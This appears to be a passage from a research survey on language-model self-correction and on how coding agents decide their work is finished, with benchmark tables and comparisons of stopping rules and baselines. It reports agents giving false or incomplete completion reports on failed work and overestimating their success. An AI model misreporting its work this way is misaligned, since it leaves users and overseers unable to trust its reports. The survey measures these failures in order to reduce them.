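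In Zhang's results, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus was about equally good at revising on two sets of questions, but its accuracy rose on one and fell slightly on the other.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 points |
| GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 points |

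On GSM8K, the break-even accuracy was 91.5%, just below the model's starting accuracy. About half of its first attempts hit a limit on reasoning length, so the result might differ if the model could always finish.

Tie and colleagues likewise found that added self-correction methods brought only marginal gains for reasoning models. They suggest that these models already check their work while producing the first answer, which would make a separate review less useful even for models that correct themselves well. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, with or without reasoning training.

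### Training models to correct themselves

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, examined why models miss their own mistakes. He planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then measured how often the model still reached the right result. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which success falls when the error is in the model's own answer rather than the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, while reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. On GSM8K problems, for example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B recovered from 91.6% of the errors planted in its own answers and 88.9% of those in the user's message.

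The difference seems to come largely from training. Ordinary training examples are mostly polished answers, while those for reasoning models contain many passages where the writer notices an error and changes course. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from a reasoning dataset, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Without any training, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot of the 14 models by 89%.

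But every test item contained an error, so a model could not lose points by doubting a correct answer, the main cause of the losses in 2023. The planted errors may also be easier to notice than a model's own. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4 to 11%. *RiddleBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in the reasoning model QwQ 32B, which correctly judged flawed reasoning in 44.1% of cases when another model had written it and in 17.3% when QwQ had written it itself.

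Other researchers train models to correct themselves. *PAG* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning on maths problems to teach a model to check its own answers. Tie and colleagues tested several models trained for self-correction on GSM8K and found changes ranging from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 28. However, they compared four different models with a single baseline of 56.8%, so these figures reflect differences between the models as well as the effect of the training.

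A separate program can also learn to predict when a revision is worthwhile, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. Zhang trained such programs on labelled examples, but they need no labels when in use. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers that the program selected raised it to 86.0%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, and the method can also miss useful revisions. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer would have raised the accuracy of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the program's selection it stayed at 56.1%.

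## How well agents judge that they have finished

A coding agent can run its program before submitting it, whereas the models in the 2023 experiments had no way to test their answers. Agents almost always run their programs and fix many mistakes as a result, but they still submit a lot of wrong work as finished.

An agent can fail by accepting wrong work, by rejecting correct work, or by running out of turns or time before it decides. A higher limit may help an agent that ran out, but not one that has already submitted wrong work.

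### How agent frameworks end a run

Developers usually build a harness from ready-made software called a framework. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined how 17 widely used frameworks determine whether a run continues after each turn. In 13, this depends on a signal from the model. Three rely on rules in the program, and the documentation of one doesn't explain how a run normally ends. The researchers chose the frameworks to cover the field rather than at random, so these numbers are only a rough guide to common practice.

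| What ends the run | Example |
|---|---|
| The model replies without calling a tool | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK |
| The model calls a tool reserved for finishing | `final_answer` in smolagents |
| The model writes an agreed phrase | CAMEL |
| A condition in the developer's program becomes true | Dify |
| The run reaches a limit on turns or cost | 20 steps by default in the Vercel AI SDK |

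Ending a run when the model replies without calling a tool is simple, but it treats every such reply as a decision to stop. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, records these runs as finished, although it has a separate status for agents that are stuck. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was supposed to carry out a research project. The model wrote a hypothesis, then stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds with the message "Ready for your next instruction." This would have been a reasonable pause in a conversation, but it ended the run with no experiments and a score of 0.

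Wang and colleagues compared two stopping rules on 12 simulated scenarios. Under the first, a message without a tool call ended the agent's turn, and 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted. Under the second, the agent had to add a progress marker to its messages, and its task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower. A missing marker ended 22.7% of those runs, while a false claim of completion ended only 1.6%. Many runs can therefore fail without the agent misjudging its work.

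### Reports of progress

In one telecom task, an agent had to raise a connection's speed to at least 200 Mbps, but it declared the job done after measuring 27.5 Mbps. Wang and colleagues tested how well models track their progress on τ²-bench, in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. The agent had to end every message with one of four labels: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or complete. A program worked out the correct label from the state of the environment. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on telecom tasks. It counts "gathering information" and "ready to act" as one label because the environment looks the same in both cases.

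| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100 | 48.1 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 usually lost track of a task's stage once work was under way, and most of their wrong labels named a stage that was already over. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes while work was under way but labeled fewer than half of the finished tasks complete. Much of this caution may be sensible. Except in tasks that end with a transfer to a human, Astra used the "complete" label only after the customer had said that the problem was solved. Astra's scores ignore a formatting error that prevented the original program from reading its labels.

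Four of the 11 models that ran the full set of telecom tasks omitted the label almost every time, so a framework that relied on it would have received little information from them.

The wording of a tool's output can also change what a model reports. In a separate scripted test, the researchers removed a tool the agent still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, perhaps because the models reported on their own part rather than the whole task. These experiments used customer service and scheduling tasks, so they don't show how often these errors occur in coding.

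### Wrong work submitted as finished

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured false acceptance for ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They found the first point in each run at which the agent had a complete solution, recreated the container as it was at that moment, and graded it. They then compared the grade with the result of the agent's own checks.

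The agents checked their work in 99.5% of these runs. The checks passed 90% of correct solutions, but they also passed 39% of wrong ones, almost twice the 20% assumed for the hypothetical agent in the earlier probability model. Only 51.5% of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct.

The agents repaired 49% of the errors they found, ranging from 24% to 76% across models. Their success rate still rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one. Running the code seems to make self-correction far more useful than it was in the 2023 question-answering experiments. The exact rates may not carry over to other settings, because all ten agents used the same harness and LLM judges decided where the first complete solution appeared.

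Agents' final reports are weak evidence of success on longer tasks too. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. Each step is a large request, such as moving an interpreter to a new version of Lua, with a time limit of two to four hours. Agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming on 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. Since they failed 65% of all steps, 57% of the completion reports that named no shortcoming were false.

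| Model | Steps failed | Steps failed after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

A report that admitted no gaps was useful evidence that a step had succeeded when it came from Claude Opus 5.5, but very little evidence when it came from Grok 4.7. The two Claude models admitted to gaps in more than half of their failed steps, and no other model did so in more than 37%.

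*DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get published research software running. The agents ended 102 of their 181 failed runs themselves, reporting success in 60 of them and partial success in 32. GPT-5.4 Mini ended 42 of its 47 failed runs itself, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended only 5 of 27. Its other failed runs reached a limit on time or steps.

Some published rates of false success look higher because they count only failed runs. Advani (2026) found in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that coding agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. This figure covers older models, such as GPT-4o, and only failed runs in which the agent stated an outcome. In a larger set of customer service runs with newer models, false success made up 36% of failures but only 6% of all runs. Across these models, it ranged from 13% of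 failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often argued in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking that it had.

### Why the agents' own checks pass

Agents that submit wrong work have usually tested it, but the tests often miss the mistake. In one project that Zeng and colleagues studied, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program that lays out web pages. It passed every public test but gave some elements, called floats, the wrong size. Two of the public tests covered the layout of floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

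An agent's own tests can also repeat its misunderstanding. While building a mail server, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test with two arguments of a command in the wrong order. It then changed its correct code to match the test, although the official standard was in its workspace.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 submissions that had failed grading. In 184 of them, the agent's last test run had passed and the agent had claimed success. About half of those last runs used the project's own test suite, as many programmers would before submitting a change.

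Other agents stopped despite having evidence that their work was unfinished. In at least 43 of the 300 failures, the agent's own output had named a test that later failed in grading, and the agent never saw that test pass after it was named. Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got an invalid number where the documentation called for 0. It accepted the result because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

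### Early stops and time limits

Agents in *Multi-step SWE* rarely failed because they ran out of time; only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step used about a quarter to a third of the allowed time, leaving well over an hour unused. In 26% of failed steps, the agent listed specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway.

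When the same model both passed and failed the same step, the successful runs were only about 5% longer, which suggests that working longer would not have been enough for the agents that failed. The agents that passed often used better checks, such as comparing their program with an independent implementation.

Time limits matter more for weaker agents. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench, found that the weakest agents, including one that used GPT-5.4 Mini, ran out of time more often than they submitted a wrong answer. Of the timed-out runs that the benchmark graded, 11.8% passed, which means the agent had done the work correctly but hadn't declared it finished.

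Models of similar age can have opposite problems, with some stopping too early and others not declaring the work finished at all. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to write whole software projects from a description. A thinking version of Qwen3 declared itself finished within 100 turns on 49% of tasks, while GPT-5 did not declare itself finished at all on 84.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 never declared itself finished within 100 turns, and failed to do so at all on only 1.9% of tasks. The 100-turn threshold is arbitrary, since an agent could complete a small project in fewer turns. Newer models have replaced all three.

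### Correct work that agents go on changing

False rejection wastes a lot of agents' time but causes them to fail few tasks. Cim and colleagues graded SWE-bench runs step by step and found that, in the median successful run, 35 to 60% of the steps came after the first correct patch, depending on the model and benchmark. Agents spent most of these steps running tests and reading code. The table shows what happened to the correct patch.

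| Model and benchmark | Stayed correct | Broken, then repaired | Broken at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |

On the multilingual tasks, Laguna-XS.2 broke 39% of its correct solutions but repaired most of them. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) describes an agent that didn't repair the solution it broke. While working on the web framework Django, the agent made exactly the same change as the reference solution on its 34th turn. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same fix again and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line, which broke the program.

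The extra steps have some value because the agent doesn't know which of its patches is correct. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the Verified tasks, and its first patch was correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct one. If it had always submitted its first patch, it would have scored about 36%. Under the same rule, Laguna-XS.2's score on the multilingual tasks would have fallen from 48% to about 25%. Continuing to work turned many more wrong patches into correct ones than the reverse.

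### Confidence and actual success

An agent that could estimate its chance of success could use that estimate to decide when to submit and when to ask for help. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. After one agent wrote a patch, a second agent using the same model read the patch and the code and estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

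The table compares these estimates with the actual results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC, before any work | AUROC, after reading the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
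| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates barely separated correct patches from wrong ones. Estimates made before the models started work were slightly more informative, possibly because a plausible patch raises a model's confidence even when the patch is wrong. But with only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

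The models became less confident when they looked at a run in progress, but this did not help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and the drop was similar in successful and failed runs.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for correct and wrong patches equally. An equal drop makes the average estimate more accurate but doesn't help an agent decide which patch to submit. For the other two models, estimates fell more for wrong patches, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

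The second agent could read the code but not change it. An agent that can write and run new tests has more evidence, so these results probably understate how well it could judge its own work. The results also come from models released in 2025.

### Choosing among several attempts

If an agent attempts the same task several times, one attempt has to be chosen for submission. The selection gap is the difference between pass@k, which assumes a perfect choice, and the success rate of the attempts actually chosen.

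Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, compared several methods for choosing among eight attempts at each task on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-RM and OpenHands Critic are models trained on earlier coding runs to predict whether a run will succeed. The two rubric methods ask an LLM to write a checklist for the task and score each attempt against it. None of these four methods uses hidden test results for the task being judged. Success rates are in percent.

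| How the attempt is chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| OpenHands Critic, best setting | 60.4 | 64.6 |
| SWE-RM | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| Adaptive Rubrics | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| Perfect choice (pass@8) | 76.2 | 78.6 |

Even the best of these methods left a gap of 13 points for Nemotron and 9 for Qwen, and achieved only about a third of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect selector would have. One problem was that the methods couldn't always tell attempts apart. Agentic Rubrics, for example, gave the top score to more than one attempt on 57% of tasks for Nemotron and 89% for Qwen.

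Stroebl and colleagues found in 2024 that imperfect unit tests limited repeated sampling in the same way. Better selection among attempts could still improve results substantially. In *Multi-step SWE*, Gemini 4 Argon solved 10.1% of projects per attempt but 27.5% at least once in four attempts.

### Better checks by the agent

The simplest remedy is a forced loop that prevents the agent from stopping early. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu reports from experience training such agents that even a crude loop helps a lot, but gives no measurements. According to Fu, the agent guesses what the grader will test, writes a few easy tests of its own, and stops when they pass. A forced loop gives the agent more time but no information about what it has missed, and the extra edits may damage work that is already correct.

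Another approach is to train agents to check their work better. Luo and colleagues let a small model, the student, work until it had a complete solution. A stronger model then took over, tested the solution and repaired any errors. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in success and trained the student to imitate the stronger model's part, so the student learned from its own typical mistakes. The method raised the success rates of three Qwen3.5 models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 10 to 17 percentage points. Training on complete runs by the stronger model produced gains that were 4 to 9 points smaller.

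A trained agent still has to write its tests from its own reading of the task. The best safeguard against a misreading is a check the agent didn't write. Zeng and colleagues report that, in a successful run of a project to build software for secure internet connections, Claude Opus 5.5 installed an independent test suite and fixed the bugs it revealed. Bug reports for ordinary programs seldom come with such a suite.

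### Learned critics and early prediction

A critic, a separate model that judges an agent's run, doesn't have to be large. Advani trained simple classifiers on the words in customer service runs and on the sequence of commands in AppWorld runs. When the customer service classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best LLM judge. The LLM judges tended to rate runs as successful when the closing message was confident, even when they had the full task specification.

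However, half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The classifier looks for patterns that often accompany failure but doesn't check whether the work is correct. A classifier trained on airline tasks did much worse on retail tasks, and vice versa. Similarly, SWE-RM was trained mostly on data from a Qwen model and helped less with Nemotron's runs than with Qwen's.

Critics can also judge a run before it ends, which saves the cost of completing hopeless attempts. The method that Yao and colleagues propose, Contextual Early Reward, works as follows:

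1. The agent starts several attempts at the same task and pauses after a fixed number of turns.
2. A search program retrieves lessons from other tasks where a judge had ranked attempts wrongly.
3. An LLM compares the unfinished attempts and writes a weighted checklist for this task. It might ask, for example, whether the agent has reproduced the bug.
4. An LLM scores every attempt and cites evidence from the run.
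5. The agent continues the most promising attempts and drops those whose scores have fallen. After several rounds, it completes the best one.

With a budget of 60 steps, this raised the success rate to 67.6% for Nemotron and 71.4% for Qwen, which is 4.2 and 2.0 points above the best method in the table. Nemotron also used about 65% fewer tokens. The method decides which attempts the agent extends and so produces different attempts, which means the comparison doesn't measure selection alone.

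Some users would also lack the advantage of the lessons, which came from runs on the other SWE-bench Verified tasks, many of them in the same projects. The researchers had used the hidden tests to learn which of those runs succeeded. A team could build a similar collection from a long record of graded work, which a team new to a project would not have.

The scores remain rough predictions, and an early score can't account for mistakes the agent makes later. When the researchers used a version of the method to train a smaller model, the checklist ranked two attempts in the same order as the hidden tests only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on these scores still worked slightly better than training on the test results, with a success rate of 51.6% compared with 49.7%.

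### Termination certificates

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, takes the final decision away from the agent. The agent may propose to finish, but it must submit a certificate that links each part of its answer to recorded evidence. The process has four steps:

1. Before the run, a trusted contract sets out which answers the task requires, which data they must cover and which calculations are allowed.
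2. During the run, the software keeps a receipt for every tool call, with its source, result and status.
3. To finish, the agent lists its answers, the receipts that support each one, and the calculation it used.
4. An ordinary program, not an LLM, checks that no answer is missing and that every receipt is genuine, successful and about the right subject and dates. It then repeats the calculations. If any check fails, the agent has to continue and receives the reason.

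Suppose a task asks for total sales in March and the agent adds up the figures for April. An LLM judge might accept the fluent answer, but the program would reject it because the dates on the receipts don't match the contract.

Liu first tested this on 288 snapshots of runs with a deliberate fault, such as a missing answer or a failed tool call. The certificate program never let an agent finish wrongly. An LLM that read the whole record did so 56 times, and a simpler critic taken from existing software did so 252 times. This test favored the program, because Liu designed the faults to break the kinds of rules it checks.

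A second experiment let agents continue after a rejection. Agents that started from incomplete work finished without enough support in none of 66 runs with certificates and in 40 of 66 with the existing software's controller. Across complete and incomplete starting points, agents reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs with certificates and 92 with the controller. Certificates added about one decision and 4,700 tokens per run.

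All of these tasks involved looking up and combining synthetic data, where someone can list the required answers in advance. The certificate shows that an answer follows from the recorded data, but not that the data are true or that the contract sets the right requirements. Software is harder to certify this way. A receipt can prove that a test ran and passed, but a contract for a bug fix would have to specify every behaviour the new code must have and every existing behaviour it must preserve. Anyone who could write that contract would already have most of what they need to write the hidden tests.

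## Error rates, turn counts and comparisons between methods

Besides the success rate, papers on coding agents often report how many turns an agent took and what share of its commands failed to run. Low figures can reflect efficiency and skill, but they also depend on what ends a run, so the same agent can get different figures under the two stopping rules.

### Turns and failed commands in InterCode

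Yang and colleagues reported both error rates and turn counts for the three InterCode prompting methods they compared using gpt-3.5-turbo. Try Again uses oracle feedback, while ReAct and Plan & Solve let the agent decide when to stop.

| Prompt | SQL, turns per episode | SQL, error rate | Bash, turns per episode | Bash, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try Again | 7.25 | 46.4% | 6.15 | 24.9% |
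| ReAct | 5.30 | 6.94% | 4.40 | 20.4% |
| Plan and Solve | 4.29 | 16.2% | 6.65 | 53.3% |

The paper concludes that the two prompts that let the model decide when to stop generally succeed more often than Try Again, with fewer turns and fewer failed commands. This is true on SQL. On Bash, both prompts had lower success rates than Try Again, and Plan and Solve also took the most turns and had more than twice Try Again's error rate.

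Multiplying the number of turns by the error rate gives the number of failed commands in an average episode. On SQL this was 3.4 for Try Again, 0.7 for Plan and Solve and 0.4 for ReAct. On Bash it was 1.5 for Try Again, 3.5 for Plan and Solve and 0.9 for ReAct.

Most of Try Again's commands came from failed episodes, so its error rates mainly reflect what the model does when it can't solve a task. Only a reward of 1 can end a Try Again episode early, so every failed episode lasts ten turns. On SQL, 52.7% of episodes failed, and they accounted for 5.27 of the average 7.25 turns per episode, or 73% of all commands. The solved episodes must have averaged about 4.2 turns. On Bash, failed episodes accounted for 87% of the commands, and solved ones averaged about 1.7 turns.

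Yang and colleagues found that the share of commands that ran without error did not improve consistently in later turns. The model tended to make small changes to its previous command, which repeated the same kind of mistake or added a new one. Looking at the database again might have helped more.

### How the stopping rule changes an error rate

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and solves half of them, each in three turns with one failed command. In one version of the test, the agent continues on each unsolved task until it reaches a ten-turn limit, with six failed commands along the way. In the other, it gives up on each of those tasks after four turns and two failed commands.

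| | Unsolved episodes run for ten turns | Agent gives up after four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in solved episodes | 150 | 150 |
| Commands in unsolved episodes | 500 | 200 |
| Failed commands, all episodes | 350 | 150 |
| Error rate | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| Average turns | 6.5 | 3.5 |

The agent solves 50% of the tasks in both versions and performs equally well on the tasks it solves, but its error rate differs by 11 points. If half of the commands in the long unsolved episodes had failed, as in the short ones, the error rate would have been 46.2%. So about 3 of the 11 points come from the greater weight of the unsolved episodes, and about 8 come from the agent's higher error rate in the added turns.

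Longer episodes can also lower the error rate. In InterCode's SQL tasks, the Try Again agent often began by querying tables that didn't exist, and it made fewer such mistakes after looking up the names. An agent that guesses badly on its first turn and then recovers will have a lower error rate over ten turns than over two. The stopping rule's effect on the error rate therefore depends on when in an episode the agent makes mistakes.

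The turn limit has a similar effect. If an evaluator raised Try Again's limit from 10 turns to 20, every unsolved episode would run longer, and the average turn count would rise unless the agent solved many more tasks. Comparing error rates or turn counts between oracle runs with different limits is therefore unreliable, even when the model and prompt are the same.

### What the prompts explain

This mechanism can't explain the whole difference between Try Again's 46.4% error rate on SQL and ReAct's 6.94%. Even if the harness had made all of ReAct's unsolved episodes continue to ten turns, and every added command had failed, ReAct's error rate would have risen only to about a third. This estimate assumes that the unsolved episodes were about as long as ReAct's average episode.

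The prompts explain much of the rest. Yang and colleagues observed that worked examples and instructions that encourage exploration make the agent less likely to invent table names on its first turn. ReAct's prompt had such examples, but Try Again's didn't. Wu and colleagues' reruns on a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo are better evidence, because they changed ReAct's examples and kept its stopping rule. Their SQL results also include their own method, StateFlow.

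| Prompt | Success rate | Turns | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try Again | 56.4% | 7.62 | 34.7% | $6.61 |
| Plan and Solve | 47.7% | 4.31 | 12.5% | $2.38 |
| ReAct, original examples | 50.7% | 5.58 | 16.3% | $17.73 |
| ReAct, edited examples | 57.7% | 5.47 | 3.8% | $18.05 |
| StateFlow | 63.7% | 5.67 | 6.8% | $3.82 |

The edited examples, in which the agent looks at the tables first, cut ReAct's error rate by about three-quarters but hardly changed the average number of turns.

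StateFlow replaces the single long prompt with a small program that gives the model a different short instruction at each stage. It always begins by listing the tables. The model then inspects them, writes a query and checks the result. If a command fails, the program sends the model to a separate error-handling stage. When Wu and colleagues removed the stage for inspecting tables, the error rate rose from 6.8% to 17.0%. Removing the error-handling stage instead raised it to 11.6%.

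Removing the checking stage lowered the error rate slightly, to 6.0%, but also lowered the success rate, from 63.7% to 62.3%. An agent that checks and corrects its work writes more commands, and some of them fail, so a lower error rate can accompany worse results.

Error rates can also vary between versions of a model. Wu and colleagues used InterCode's code for ReAct and Plan and Solve, but ReAct's error rate on SQL rose from 6.94% in the original experiment to 16.3% in theirs, and Plan and Solve's error rate on Bash fell from 53.3% to 25.8%. Oracle stopping did not cause either change, since neither prompt uses it.

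Some differences may come from what the evaluator counts as a command. InterCode counts `submit` as an action, and `submit` never fails. ReAct averaged 4.40 turns on Bash, so if nearly every episode ended with a submission, only about 3.4 of those turns were other commands. The error rate among those commands would be about 26%, slightly above Try Again's 24.9% rather than below it.

### What a turn count measures

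Under oracle stopping, the turn count of a solved episode is the number of turns until the first correct result. Under self-determined stopping, it also includes any later checks and the submission itself. An agent that checks its work can therefore look slower than one that reached the correct result on the same turn but submitted it without checking.

A low turn count can also mean that the agent gave up or accepted a wrong answer. On Bash, ReAct took the fewest turns of the three prompts and had the lowest success rate. Dividing the average number of turns by the success rate gives the turns spent per solved task, which penalizes quick failures.

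| Prompt | SQL, turns per solved task | Bash, turns per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Try Again | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| ReAct | 9.0 | 21.5 |
| Plan and Solve | 8.7 | 23.8 |

By this measure, ReAct was much less efficient than Try Again on Bash, although its episodes were shorter. The measure still doesn't correct for the difference in stopping rules. Under Try Again, the harness ends each solved episode immediately, which lowers the turn count, but keeps every unsolved episode running, which raises it.

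Cost comparisons have the same problem. On SWE-bench, an agent usually takes many more steps after its first correct patch, and an oracle saves the cost of those steps. In the reruns by Wu and colleagues, Try Again cost much less than ReAct on SQL, but prompt length was an important reason. ReAct's prompt had 2,043 tokens and the harness sent it again on every turn, whereas StateFlow's longest instruction had about 400.

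### Later papers that reuse the baselines

Researchers often copy earlier scores into their own tables to avoid new runs. If those scores came from an oracle setting, the comparison mixes two stopping rules. Three papers from 2024 use InterCode's Try Again scores or rerun the method, and each handles this problem differently.

*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) presents LEAP, a way of training agents. Wu and colleagues introduce StateFlow, and *How Can LLM Guide RL?* introduces SLINVIT, a search method. The table shows how each comparison is probably affected when only one of the methods has an oracle. Differences are in percentage points, and a positive difference means the new method scored higher.

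| Comparison | Difference | Side with the oracle | Probable effect on the new method | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP and Try Again with GPT-4, Bash | +23 | Try Again | Makes it look worse | Model, training, tasks, prompt |
| StateFlow and Try Again, SQL | +7 | Try Again | Makes it look worse | Prompt |
| StateFlow and Try Again, Bash | −14 | Try Again | Makes it look worse | Prompt |
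| SLINVIT and ReAct, SQL | +12 | SLINVIT | Makes it look better | Prompt, number of commands tried |
| SLINVIT and ReAct, Bash | +40 | SLINVIT | Makes it look better | Prompt, number of commands tried |

#### LEAP

LEAP trains a student model using a teacher model that can see the correct Bash command. When the student fails a task, the teacher rewrites some of the student's reasoning and actions, and the student trains on the corrected version. The teacher's instructions forbid it from giving away the answer, because the student must learn steps it could have worked out from what it saw. At test time the student has no teacher and no access to the correct command, so its score doesn't come from an oracle setting.

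The best LEAP agent, based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, solved 71.8% of the test tasks. The results table also lists 71.3% for ReAct with GPT-4o and 48.5% for GPT-4, the latter taken from InterCode's leaderboard. Choudhury and Sodhi identify the leaderboard entries as Try Again baselines and mark them with an asterisk to note that those scores cover all 200 tasks, while their own cover only the test half. They don't mention that Try Again is an oracle setting, whereas their own agent had to submit a final command.

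The difference in tasks affects the comparison, but Yang and colleagues' results can be used to correct for it. Choudhury and Sodhi trained on the first two of InterCode's four groups of Bash tasks and tested on the last two. If they kept InterCode's order, the published percentages imply that the test groups contain 60 and 27 tasks, and that GPT-4 with Try Again solved 31 and 16 of them. Its success rate on those 87 tasks would then be 54%, and LEAP's lead over it would fall from 23 percentage points to 18.

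Removing the oracle from Try Again would probably widen the lead again, but it wouldn't show how much of the lead comes from LEAP, because ReAct with GPT-4o had almost the same score without LEAP's training. The half-point difference is less than one task out of 87.

ReAct also did surprisingly well here. Wu and colleagues measured only 31.5% for ReAct with GPT-4-Turbo on all the Bash tasks. A newer model and a somewhat easier set of tasks seem unlikely to explain a gain of 40 points. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote their own prompt, which may have helped the agent finish with the output that InterCode's grader requires.

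The paper's most reliable comparisons are between versions of its own agents, which used the same test tasks and way of submitting. One round of LEAP training raised the success rate from 60.3% to 71.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 41.4% to 49.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

#### StateFlow

Wu and colleagues report Try Again in an appendix rather than in their main tables. They label it an oracle setting and explain that the agent receives the true reward and that its best result counts. Their other agents decide when to stop, and only the result just before submission counts. They ran all the methods themselves on the same model, so the prompt and the stopping rule are the main remaining differences.

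On SQL, StateFlow's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than Try Again's, even though only Try Again used an oracle to decide when to stop. Stopping the same StateFlow agent at its first correct result could not have lowered its score, so its lead would have been at least as large if both methods had used oracle stopping.

On Bash, StateFlow scored 36.0% and Try Again 49.5%. The paper's main text says StateFlow outperforms the other methods on Bash, which is correct for the methods in its main table that decide for themselves when to stop. The appendix results can't show whether StateFlow would still trail Try Again if both had to make that decision.

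The paper uses a different rule on its other benchmark, ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. The game reports when the task is done, which ends the run for every method. StateFlow solved 83.3% of these tasks and ReAct 55.5%. The comparison is fair because both methods had this signal, but the scores don't measure whether the agent would have detected on its own that it had finished.

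#### SLINVIT

SLINVIT uses InterCode's true reward to choose its commands. Before each command, it works as follows:

1. The model proposes several possible next commands.
2. The method tries each one in a separate copy of the episode.
3. From there, the model continues on its own to the turn limit, and the method records the rewards that it earns.
4. The method gives each proposed command $a$ the score $\hat{V}(s') + \lambda\,\pi(a \mid s)$. Here $\hat{V}(s')$ is the value estimated from those rewards, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model assigned to the command, and $\lambda$ sets how much that probability matters.
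5. It carries out the command with the highest score in the real episode.

On InterCode, the rewards in the third step come from comparing the results with the reference answer. This gives the method more help than Try Again gets, because it can estimate a command's outcome before committing to it. On SQL, where the reward is nearly always 0 or 1, the method mostly searches for a command after which the model found the right answer.

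SLINVIT had success rates of 70.6% on SQL and 60.8% on Bash, compared with 58.7% and 20.5% for ReAct. The SLINVIT paper states that it uses InterCode's original reward, but its results tables don't distinguish methods that have access to the reward from those that don't. Try Again is a better baseline than ReAct because, like SLINVIT, it has access to the reward. Another table lists the same maximum number of samples per episode for all three methods, including the trial commands that SLINVIT uses in its search.

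| Method | SQL, 10 samples | SQL, 30 samples | Bash, 10 samples | Bash, 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try Again | 48.5 | 51.0 | 34.7 | 50.3 |
| ReAct | 52.6 | 53.7 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| SLINVIT | 52.8 | 64.0 | 46.2 | 54.3 |

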